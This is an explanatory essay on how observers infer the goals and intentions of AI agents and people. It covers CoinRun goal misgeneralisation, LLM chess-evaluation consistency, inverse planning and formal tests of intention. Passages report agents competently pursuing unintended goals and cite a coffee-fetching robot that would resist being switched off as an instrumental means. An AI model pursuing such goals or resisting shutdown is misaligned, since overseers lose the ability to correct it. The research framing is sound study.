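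Language models fail similar checks far more often. In *Beyond Accuracy* (December 2025), Hu, Cao and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluate 500 pairs of equivalent positions per test. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight. For left-right reflections, DeepSeek Chat was consistent in 76 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 73.2 per cent. (Many of the original positions still allowed castling, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent, though the chess engine Stockfish scored both versions almost the same.) For 180-degree rotations of pawnless boards, no model was consistent in more than 10.6 per cent of pairs.

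The models' error messages suggest that this happened because they misread the rotated boards. They declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. When a player misreads the board, its evaluation is very weak evidence of what it would try to achieve on a board it could read. Five of the six models also answered without a separate reasoning step, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first.

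### Moving the coin

The designers of a chess program know that they rewarded winning, but a player can learn to pursue something other than what was rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall. An agent pursuing the coin and an agent heading right would do equally well on these levels, so researchers could not tell from success in training which goal an agent had learned.

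Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach.

Success rates alone can hide the fact that an agent is moving right rather than seeking the coin, because the coin often lies on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it reports that this agent kept moving right past the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their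 agent missed the coin slightly less often than that policy would, so the coin may have weakly attracted it.

With a solid end wall, an agent that aims to go right behaves the same as one that aims to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell the two goals apart. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's training used a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. An observer who took them for the agent's goal would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall. An agent's evaluations can therefore be consistent and still be a poor guide to its goal.

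In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and use them to open chests. Only the chests brought reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. They found a comparable failure in an agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Other researchers have since examined the inside of such an agent's network.

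### Would the player adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A *policy* here is a player's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can choose left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of finding it are:

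Choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, choosing left gives it a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore switch to left once it has learned about the ice. It should also switch if the ice stays as it was but the cheese is usually on the left.

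The same approach can distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues contrast such a mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a water pipe, but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky fit like the rock's for agency.

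It matters that the mouse has learned about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a policy is settled, which the policy can adapt to, from changes made afterwards. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. On this definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. The same is generally true of a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

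In the CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, and the frozen policy ran past it. When they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the resulting agents went for it far more often. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The training process thus responds to where the coin is, even though one of the policies it produced does not. The claim that "the system is after the coin" could therefore be true of the training process but false of that policy.

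The causal criterion, applied strictly, is therefore a poor test of a finished player. Arghal and colleagues' language model navigates new grids without retraining. Kenton and colleagues' definition wouldn't count that as adapting, because the model's rule for choosing steps from a grid stays the same. Counterfactual positions test whether this fixed rule still produces actions that lead to the supposed goal. Chess programs that search are an intermediate case. If an engineer changed how knights move in such a program's code, it would calculate different moves straight away, whereas a policy network on its own would need retraining.

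### When the player can't cope

Unusual positions may test a player's competence instead of its goals. A program whose goal is to put a knight on d5 might move it there even when a black pawn on c6 can take it, because the program overlooks the capture. Arghal and colleagues list capability among the factors that can confound any behavioural measure of goals.

Some failures look different from the pursuit of a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues applied the agents-and-devices calculation to policies in a grid world. One policy walked reliably to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. It gave 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when they moved its starting point. But the calculation doesn't help with a player that pursues the right goal clumsily.

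Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose to measure a player against its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is noisy, so it helps to measure several times. Suppose that random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, that the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and that they would average 16.6 cm if it measured as well as it can. The model has gained 1.2 cm over random choices out of a possible 1.6 cm, so it scores 0.75. A less capable model would score 1 if it built towers as tall as its own abilities allow.

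Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to state one block's height. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They tested eight models, all now old, in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 for goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without doing so. On a task that required planning and then building, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness.

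This is a good reply to the objection about competence because it makes the objection testable. Researchers could have the program play Black just after the knight lands on d5, where the pawn on c6 can capture it. If the program takes the knight, it can see the capture, so its own move to d5 as White is harder to explain as an oversight. Researchers could also ask a language model to list the pieces on a rotated board before asking who is winning.

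CoinRun is less clear. The agent could still run and jump in the altered levels, but Langosco and colleagues mention that it may not have recognised a coin that was no longer beside a wall. If so, the agent still wasn't aiming for the coin, but it would be wrong to say that it saw the coin and preferred to go right.

The measure assumes that a task divides naturally into subtasks, that the player understands how they fit together, and that it tries at least as hard at the subtasks as at the whole. The score also covers only the goal that the researchers set. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. A model that stops measuring early would get the same score whether it had little drive to build the tower or a strong drive to finish quickly.

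## How are goals inferred from a sequence of moves?

Everitt and colleagues scored models on a goal that the researchers had set. But an observer watching an unfamiliar player may have only some moves and a few guesses about the player's goal. *Inverse planning* is a way to rank those guesses. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how a planner with that goal would probably have moved, then favours the goals that make the observed moves most likely.

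### From a planner to a probability

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe set out a version of the method in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2006). Let *g* be a goal, *s* the player's situation (in a maze, the square it stands on) and *a* an action it could take there. The observer starts with a *prior* P(*g*), the probability she gives each goal before seeing any moves.

Next she needs a planner that tells her how good each action would be for each goal:

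Q_g(s, a) = V_g(s′) − C(a)

Here s′ is the situation the action leads to, C(a) is the cost of the action, and V_g(s′) is the value of being in s′ for a player that wants g. If an action can have several outcomes, the observer averages V_g over them. In a maze where each step costs 1 until the player reaches the exit it wants, V_g(s′) is minus the number of steps left.

Players make mistakes, so the observer assumes that better actions are only more probable, not certain:

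P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b))

The sum is over every action b available in s. As in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, β represents how reliably the player pursues the goal.

Finally, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the moves a₁ to a_t that the player made in situations s₁ to s_t:

P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_t | s_t, g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal, then divides each value by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, her revised probability for each goal.

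### Three moves in a small maze

Suppose a maze is shaped like a T. The player comes out of the stem into the crossbar and a door shuts behind it, so it can only go left or right. The left exit is three steps away and the right exit is five. The observer begins by giving each exit a probability of 0.5. The player takes two steps left, stopping next to the exit, then takes one step back.

For a player that wants the left exit, a first step to the left costs 1 and leaves two steps, so Q = −3. A step to the right costs 1 and leaves four, so Q = −5. With β = 0.5, the probability of stepping left is:

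e^(−1.5) / (e^(−1.5) + e^(−2.5)) = 0.73

If the player wants the right exit, Q is −7 for a step left and −5 for a step right, so a step left has a probability of only 0.27. After one step left, the posterior probability that the player wants the left exit is therefore 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73. Later moves work the same way, because each step takes the player nearer to one exit and further from the other.

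| After this move | Left exit, β = 0.5 | Left exit, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First step left | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Second step left | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| Step back to the right | 0.73 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the player stepped away from the left exit when it was right beside it. A player with β = 2 that wants the left exit makes that mistake less than one time in fifty. The posterior for the left exit is still 0.98, because Bayes' rule only compares the two exits with each other, and a player that wanted the right exit would have had to make two such mistakes.

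The observer could conclude that she overestimated the player's reliability. Averaged over the two exits, the whole path has a probability of 0.098 at β = 0.5 and only 0.009 at β = 2. If she was undecided between those values beforehand, she should now favour the less reliable player by about eleven to one. (A coin would produce the path with a probability of 0.125, so neither model does well.)

The choice rule also treats each mistake as a separate random error. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes the rule as widely used but claims only that it handles deviations that aren't systematic. The step back may have been deliberate. Perhaps the player changed its mind, or wanted to touch the square beside the left exit before leaving by the right one.

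### Which goals do people infer?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested which of these explanations people use. They compared four models of an observer:

- The fixed-goal model assumes that the player has one goal throughout.
- The changing-goal model allows the goal to change after any action, with probability γ.
- The subgoal model allows the player to visit some other place on the way to its final goal.
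- The heuristic model looks only at the latest move and takes the goal to be whatever the player just moved towards.

The models' estimates can differ widely in the T-shaped maze. Suppose that β is 2 and that after each move the player has a 25 per cent chance of picking an exit afresh. After the step back, the probability that the player now wants the left exit is 0.11 under this changing-goal model, compared with 0.98 under the fixed-goal model and 0.02 under the heuristic model.

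In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Baker and colleagues told them that the dot was an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the lower right corner, because the gap was the shorter way there.

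In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path, then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths to a single marked goal and predicted which route the alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's.

| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Heuristic |
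|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal during the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did nearly as well as the changing-goal model in the first experiment because the latest move usually pointed to the same goal as the rest of the path. Their predictions differed when the dot had just passed the wall and its latest step was equally consistent with either right-hand corner. If the dot had gone round the wall despite the gap, people still rated the upper corner almost twice as likely as the lower one, whereas the heuristic gave the two corners about the same probability. If the next step then pointed clearly to the lower corner, people switched to it at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave the upper corner a higher probability.

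The third experiment reversed the ranking. When several paths from different starting points detoured through the same unmarked square with no obstacle to explain it, people came to expect the same detour from a new starting point. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. The changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of goal, so it does not predict that the next path will detour through the same square.

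No single model best matched people's judgements in every experiment, which is a little awkward for the theory. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the paths they have seen in an experiment. In each experiment, the model that gave the paths the highest probability was also the one that best matched people's judgements. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

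These are also correlations with human opinion, so they don't measure how often people's interpretations are right. They are good evidence that people interpret movement as roughly efficient pursuit of a goal, at least in simple mazes. Participants did not have to decide whether the dot had a goal at all, a question that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices addresses.

Infants also seem to expect agents to move efficiently. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues, which Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe, infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, infants looked longer at the circle if it still jumped than if it went straight, which suggests that the jump surprised them. Infants who had first seen the same jumps with no obstacle to clear looked equally long at the jump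 and the straight path.

### Players that plan only part of the way

The choice rule assumes that a player knows how good every action is and makes mistakes only when choosing among them. But players often fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes this kind of failure in the observer's model.

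Their model player first draws a random budget, the number of situations it will examine before it stops planning. It then searches for a route, usually examining situations that seem to lie on the shortest path to its goal. When the budget runs out, it adopts the route to the last situation it reached as a partial plan. It follows this plan without replanning until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget and plans again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Bratman here, and their player has some of the persistence that he thought essential to intentions.

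The observer's method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, runs this player in reverse:

1. It starts with many hypotheses, each of which is a guess at the player's goal.
2. When a move arrives, it extends a hypothesis's plan only if that plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
3. It gives more weight to hypotheses whose plans led to the position that the observer saw.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, it drops the weakest. It can also propose new goals and plans that fit the moves better.

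The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight that belongs to hypotheses with that goal. The method saves a lot of work because the observer doesn't have to compute a complete solution for every possible goal before the player starts.

One test used a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key could open only one door. In one example, the player needed two keys from the bottom of the maze to get the blue gem. Instead, it used its first key on the nearest door on the way to that gem, and could then no longer reach it. An observer who assumed that players only pursue goals they can reach would have to rule out the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search dropped the red gem as a candidate when the player walked past its door, and identified the blue gem as the goal when the player wasted the key. The mistake was evidence for the blue gem because a short-sighted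 plan to get it would lead to that mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with those of eight people on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation between the two sets of inferences was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method based on the noisy choice rule. On one path, the player turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. The noisy-choice method still favoured the yellow gem, because it treats backtracking as a fairly likely mistake. The fixed-goal observer made the same kind of error in the T-shaped maze.

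This comparison involved only eight people, so it is suggestive at best, and the results for accuracy are more mixed. A quarter of the way along the simulated paths in the gem maze, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases. The figure was 44 per cent for a noisy-choice method that had access to the paths in advance to help its calculations converge. Three quarters of the way along, Sequential Inverse Plan Search was still at 74 per cent, while the noisy-choice method had reached 80 per cent. The simulated inefficient paths also came from the same kind of player that Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes. Its results with five human players are more impressive. It identified their goals in 79 per cent of cases in the gem maze, and in 73 per cent in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell words.

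The observer in these experiments chose from at most 20 listed goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this limit by having the observer come up with possible goals based on the moves she sees. For example, when a player of the block game puts an "i" on top of an "n", the observer adds "pink" to her candidates and then tests it against later moves in the usual way.

### What a pause reveals

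A player that thinks for a long time about a move is probably doing something difficult. In *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (2023), Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky report that people use thinking time to infer goals, and that goal-recognition programs improved when they took planning time into account, sometimes substantially if they had seen only a few moves.

To include timing, the observer multiplies in one more term:

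P(g | moves, times) ∝ P(g) × P(moves | g) × P(times | g)

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, measured how much each term matters to people. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They recruited 100 people and excluded five. Participants first tried to solve puzzles, some of which had no solution. They then watched another player make a few moves and judged which of two squares the player was pushing the box towards.

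In the first phase, people spent an average of 2.84 seconds planning for easy goals and 7.75 seconds for hard ones. Suppose times follow a bell curve around each average, with an illustrative standard deviation of 3 seconds. A player with the hard goal would then be about 2.5 times as likely to pause for 7 seconds as a player with the easy one.

Observers responded only weakly to pauses. The table gives the average probability they assigned to one of the two goals before they saw any moves, after a quick decision and after a slow one.

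| Goal that observers rated | No moves seen | Quick decision | Slow decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easy goal, when the other was hard | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The goal with one good route, when the other had two | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Zhang and colleagues expected observers to take a pause as a sign that the player was pursuing the goal with two routes, since the player would have to choose between them. The pause had almost no effect on what observers inferred. They may have been right to disregard it, because solvers took only 0.9 seconds longer on average when there were two routes.

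Moves affected people's judgements much more than timing did. The average probability people gave a goal rose from 0.56 to 0.81 when the decisive step in a puzzle pointed to it, and fell to 0.24 when the step pointed the other way. Of the models that Zhang and colleagues compared with people's judgements, the best ignored timing. Adding timing improved the fit where one goal was easy and worsened it elsewhere. The best model assumed that players plan as they go, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' player, and it fitted people's judgements much better than models in which players plan the whole route in advance.

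People also had expectations before they saw any moves, and these depended mainly on how difficult each goal was. Zhang and colleagues model this prior by adding 5 to the length of the shortest solution for each of the two goals, with a cap for unsolvable goals, and making each goal's probability inversely proportional to the result. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91. In the T-shaped maze, the scores would be 8 for the left exit and 10 for the right, so the left exit would start at 10/18, or 0.56. At β = 0.5, the first step left would then raise it to 0.77 instead of 0.73.

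Timing is less useful as evidence about many artificial players. A standard policy network does the same amount of arithmetic in every position, so it takes no longer on hard decisions than on easy ones.

### Many rewards fit the same moves

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, the observer tries to infer a whole reward function instead of choosing among possible destinations. A reward function assigns a number to every situation or action, measuring how much the player gains from it. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The simplest gives the same reward for everything, which fits any behaviour because every move is then equally good.

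Suppose an ideally rational player in the T-shaped maze walks straight to the left exit. It may want that exit in particular, or it may want to get out by any exit and choose the left one because it is nearer. These are different reward functions, but an observer who only ever sees the player start from the same place can't tell which one it has.

The problem gets worse if the player may be irrational. In the choice rule, β and Q appear only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A player that steps left may want to reach the left exit and choose sensibly, or it may want to avoid the left exit and reliably choose the worst actions for avoiding it. These two players would behave identically in every maze. Knowing that training rewarded the player for reaching the left exit wouldn't distinguish them, because both would have earned the reward.

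The self-defeating player's description is longer by only two minus signs, so it is hard to dismiss as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann state their conclusion about this problem in the title of their 2017 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. To separate a player's goals from its irrationality, an observer has to assume something about how players go wrong that doesn't come from the moves. Two sensible assumptions are that β is positive, which Baker and colleagues use, and that players plan too short a distance ahead, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use.

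If the observer only wants to predict the player, the two minus signs don't matter. Less extreme cases can matter even for prediction. A chess player who keeps bringing the queen out early may like sharp positions, or may overlook how easily the opponent can attack it. Past games could fit both explanations, but a lesson on the dangers would probably change the habit only if the player had been overlooking them.

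When the observer can assume that the player is optimal, the remaining ambiguity is easier to reduce. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from the way rewards are written down. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the player's behavior. Amin and Singh argue that this kind is unavoidable but in some ways superficial. *Experimental* ambiguity exists because the observer hasn't seen the player in the right environments. Amin and Singh prove that she can eliminate it by choosing those environments well, and in one setting they study, a small number of environments is enough.

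In the T-shaped maze, the observer could start the player one step from the right exit. If the player wants any exit, it will go right, but if it wants the left exit in particular, it will walk the whole length of the crossbar. Changing the position in chess can also help tell possible goals apart. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and aims to learn rewards that carry over to new tasks.

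All this assumes that the observer knows how the player thinks the world works. Bellot and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They ask how well an observer can predict a player's behaviour in a new environment when the player acts on a model of the world that the observer can't see. They derive bounds on the behaviour that remains possible given everything the observer has seen. One proof constructs a set of beliefs that matches all the observations and assigns the most extreme possible outcomes to the unobserved cases.

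A simplified example shows how wide such a range can be. Suppose a lamp over the left exit is lit on 60 per cent of days. The exit is open on 90 per cent of the days when the lamp is lit, and on 50 per cent of the others. The player has learned all this and tends to go left when it sees the light. An experimenter now keeps the lamp on every day. On the 60 per cent of days when it would have been lit anyway, the player should expect the exit to be open 90 per cent of the time, which accounts for 54 per cent of all days. For the other 40 per cent, the player can't tell from experience how often the exit will be open. It might believe that the lamp controls the lock, or only indicates whether someone has opened the door. Its estimate of how often the exit will be open could lie anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent.

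If the right-hand exit is open on 70 per cent of days, the observer can't predict which way the player will go, even if she knows it is perfectly rational and wants only to get out. She could find out by switching on the lamp and watching, provided the player knows she has switched it on.

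## How is an intended outcome told apart from a side effect?

An observer who knows what a player wants can still misread a move, because one move usually has several results. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on h5, a rook on e3, a knight on e7 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on f8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. A program playing White takes the h7 pawn with its queen, giving check. Black's king has to take the queen, because the knight covers g8. The rook then moves to h3, giving checkmate.

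White lost its queen, Black's king came out to h7, and White gave mate. Chess players would normally say that the program playing White aimed for mate, drew out the king as a means to it, and accepted the loss of the queen. Researchers have tried to define these differences precisely enough to calculate them.

### Would the program still play the move?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. To test this, an observer supposes the outcome is guaranteed and asks whether some other action would then be at least as good.

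On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the sacrifice is worth 1. The program could instead have retreated its queen to d1 and stayed a knight ahead, which is worth, say, 0.8.

| What the observer guarantees | Worth of the retreat | Did the program intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | – |
| White gives mate | 1 | Yes |
| Black's king comes to h7, and the pawn there is gone | 1, because the rook can then give mate | Yes |
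| White loses its queen | −0.8, say | No |

Separating the end from the means takes another test. If a white pawn on g3 blocks the rook's path to h3, the sacrifice still draws the king to h7, but the program should no longer play it, because drawing the king out was only a means to mate.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state the test for a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with equations for how they affect one another. The *reference set* REF(a) contains the alternatives with which the observer compares an action a. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O satisfies

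E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u(a′, with O′ fixed as a would leave it)]

and no smaller part of O′ does. Here u is the agent's utility, and E is the average over everything the agent thinks might happen.

The larger set O′ allows for actions with more than one reason. Suppose that giving up a pawn loses 1 point but opens a file and shuts in a bishop, each worth 1.5 points, for a net gain of 2. If the program were guaranteed the open file either way, keeping the pawn would be worth only 1.5, so it would still give up the pawn. The same is true if it were guaranteed only the shut-in bishop. If it were guaranteed both, keeping the pawn would be worth 3 and it would keep the pawn, so it intended both outcomes. O′ must be the smallest set that changes the decision, because otherwise any side effect listed alongside the real reasons would also count as intended.

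Under a further definition, the value of a variable that the agent intended is the best one it thought possible. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

### One event or two?

The verdict on the queen is less certain than the table suggests, because it treats the loss of the queen and the king's arrival on h7 as separate results, even though the king reaches h7 by taking the queen. If the model represents the loss as the cause of the king's arrival, then guaranteeing the loss also makes mate possible. In that case the retreat is worth 1, and the program did intend to lose its queen.

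Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can divert it onto a side track that loops back to the main one, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intended to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a variable only for his death, the agent intended his death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the second model suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

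In chess there is a good reason to prefer the finer model. In other positions, White can lose the queen without drawing out the king, and losing it that way doesn't help. Suppose also that Black has trapped the queen, so White will lose it anyway. The program would still choose to lose it on h7, so losing the queen can't be the reason for choosing h7.

Adding variables can also seem ad hoc. Suppose a student studies for an exam. Good grades are worth 10 to her and lead to a job worth another 10, while the effort of studying subtracts 1. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would have no reason to study. The job therefore never belongs to a smallest set, so the definition implies that she did not intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment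 that good grades bring. This works, but the modeller has to know the right answer beforehand to see that the variable is missing.

### Compared with what?

The reference set matters just as much. In another of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that will impress his girlfriend and turns down the one that would please his parents. If taking the job is compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it is compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

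In chess, this can leave a move with no intended outcome. Suppose the reference set includes a second move that also forces mate. That move is already as good as the sacrifice before the observer guarantees anything, so the smallest set is empty, and the program counts as having intended nothing by its sacrifice. This is a reasonable answer to why it preferred one mate to the other, but not to why it gave up its queen.

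### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the guaranteed-outcome test but applies it to particular circumstances. Its main example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm's utility is highest then, but it can't influence whether this happens. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, since that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues reasonably call this backwards.

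They call a complete specification of everything left to chance a *setting*. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in a setting e if there is a set **Y** that includes O, a set of settings w for each variable in **Y**, with e among those for O, and an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with each variable in **Y** held at the value π would give it, in its settings w only]

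Again, no smaller sets may satisfy this. If Black's computer will crash and forfeit one game in a hundred whatever White plays, the smallest set excludes those games, so White doesn't intentionally cause those wins by making the sacrifice. Ward and colleagues prove that agents intentionally cause only outcomes that their decision brings about in their own model of the world, and that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent values.

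An agent can therefore foresee an outcome without intending it. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. An agent does intend the means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If the result of any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so it intends each of them.

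The agent's beliefs matter because the calculation uses the agent's own model. In an old example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend the death.

### Fixing the outcome and watching

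An observer rarely knows an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every such change to the environment and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

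The second condition can easily fail in chess. If mate is guaranteed either way, the sacrifice and the retreat are both worth 1. A program that plays whichever of two equal moves it finds first might still sacrifice its queen, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it was not aiming for mate.

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to existing CoinRun results. The standard agent kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Strictly, the test requires checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which they call infeasible. For the standard agent, the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

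They also tried the test on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana, but not if the user mentioned an apple. When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana".

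The test worked less well in the last case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 realise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A control prompt could mention C-4 without the user claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refuses that prompt, then the mention of C-4 changed its answer, not the user's claim to know how to make it. Ward and colleagues report only one reply to each prompt, so these cases show how to apply the test but are weak evidence about GPT-4.

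### How close did the player come to the best it could do?

After a car crash, nobody can guarantee the outcome and run the events again. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead compare what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done to bring about an event. From a given situation, let P_max be the probability of the event under the policy most likely to cause it, P_min the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_agent the probability under the agent's own policy. Then:

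scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope measures how much the agent could influence the event, and the quotient measures how far it used that influence to make the event happen. For a sequence of situations, researchers average the scopes and take an average of the quotients weighted by scope.

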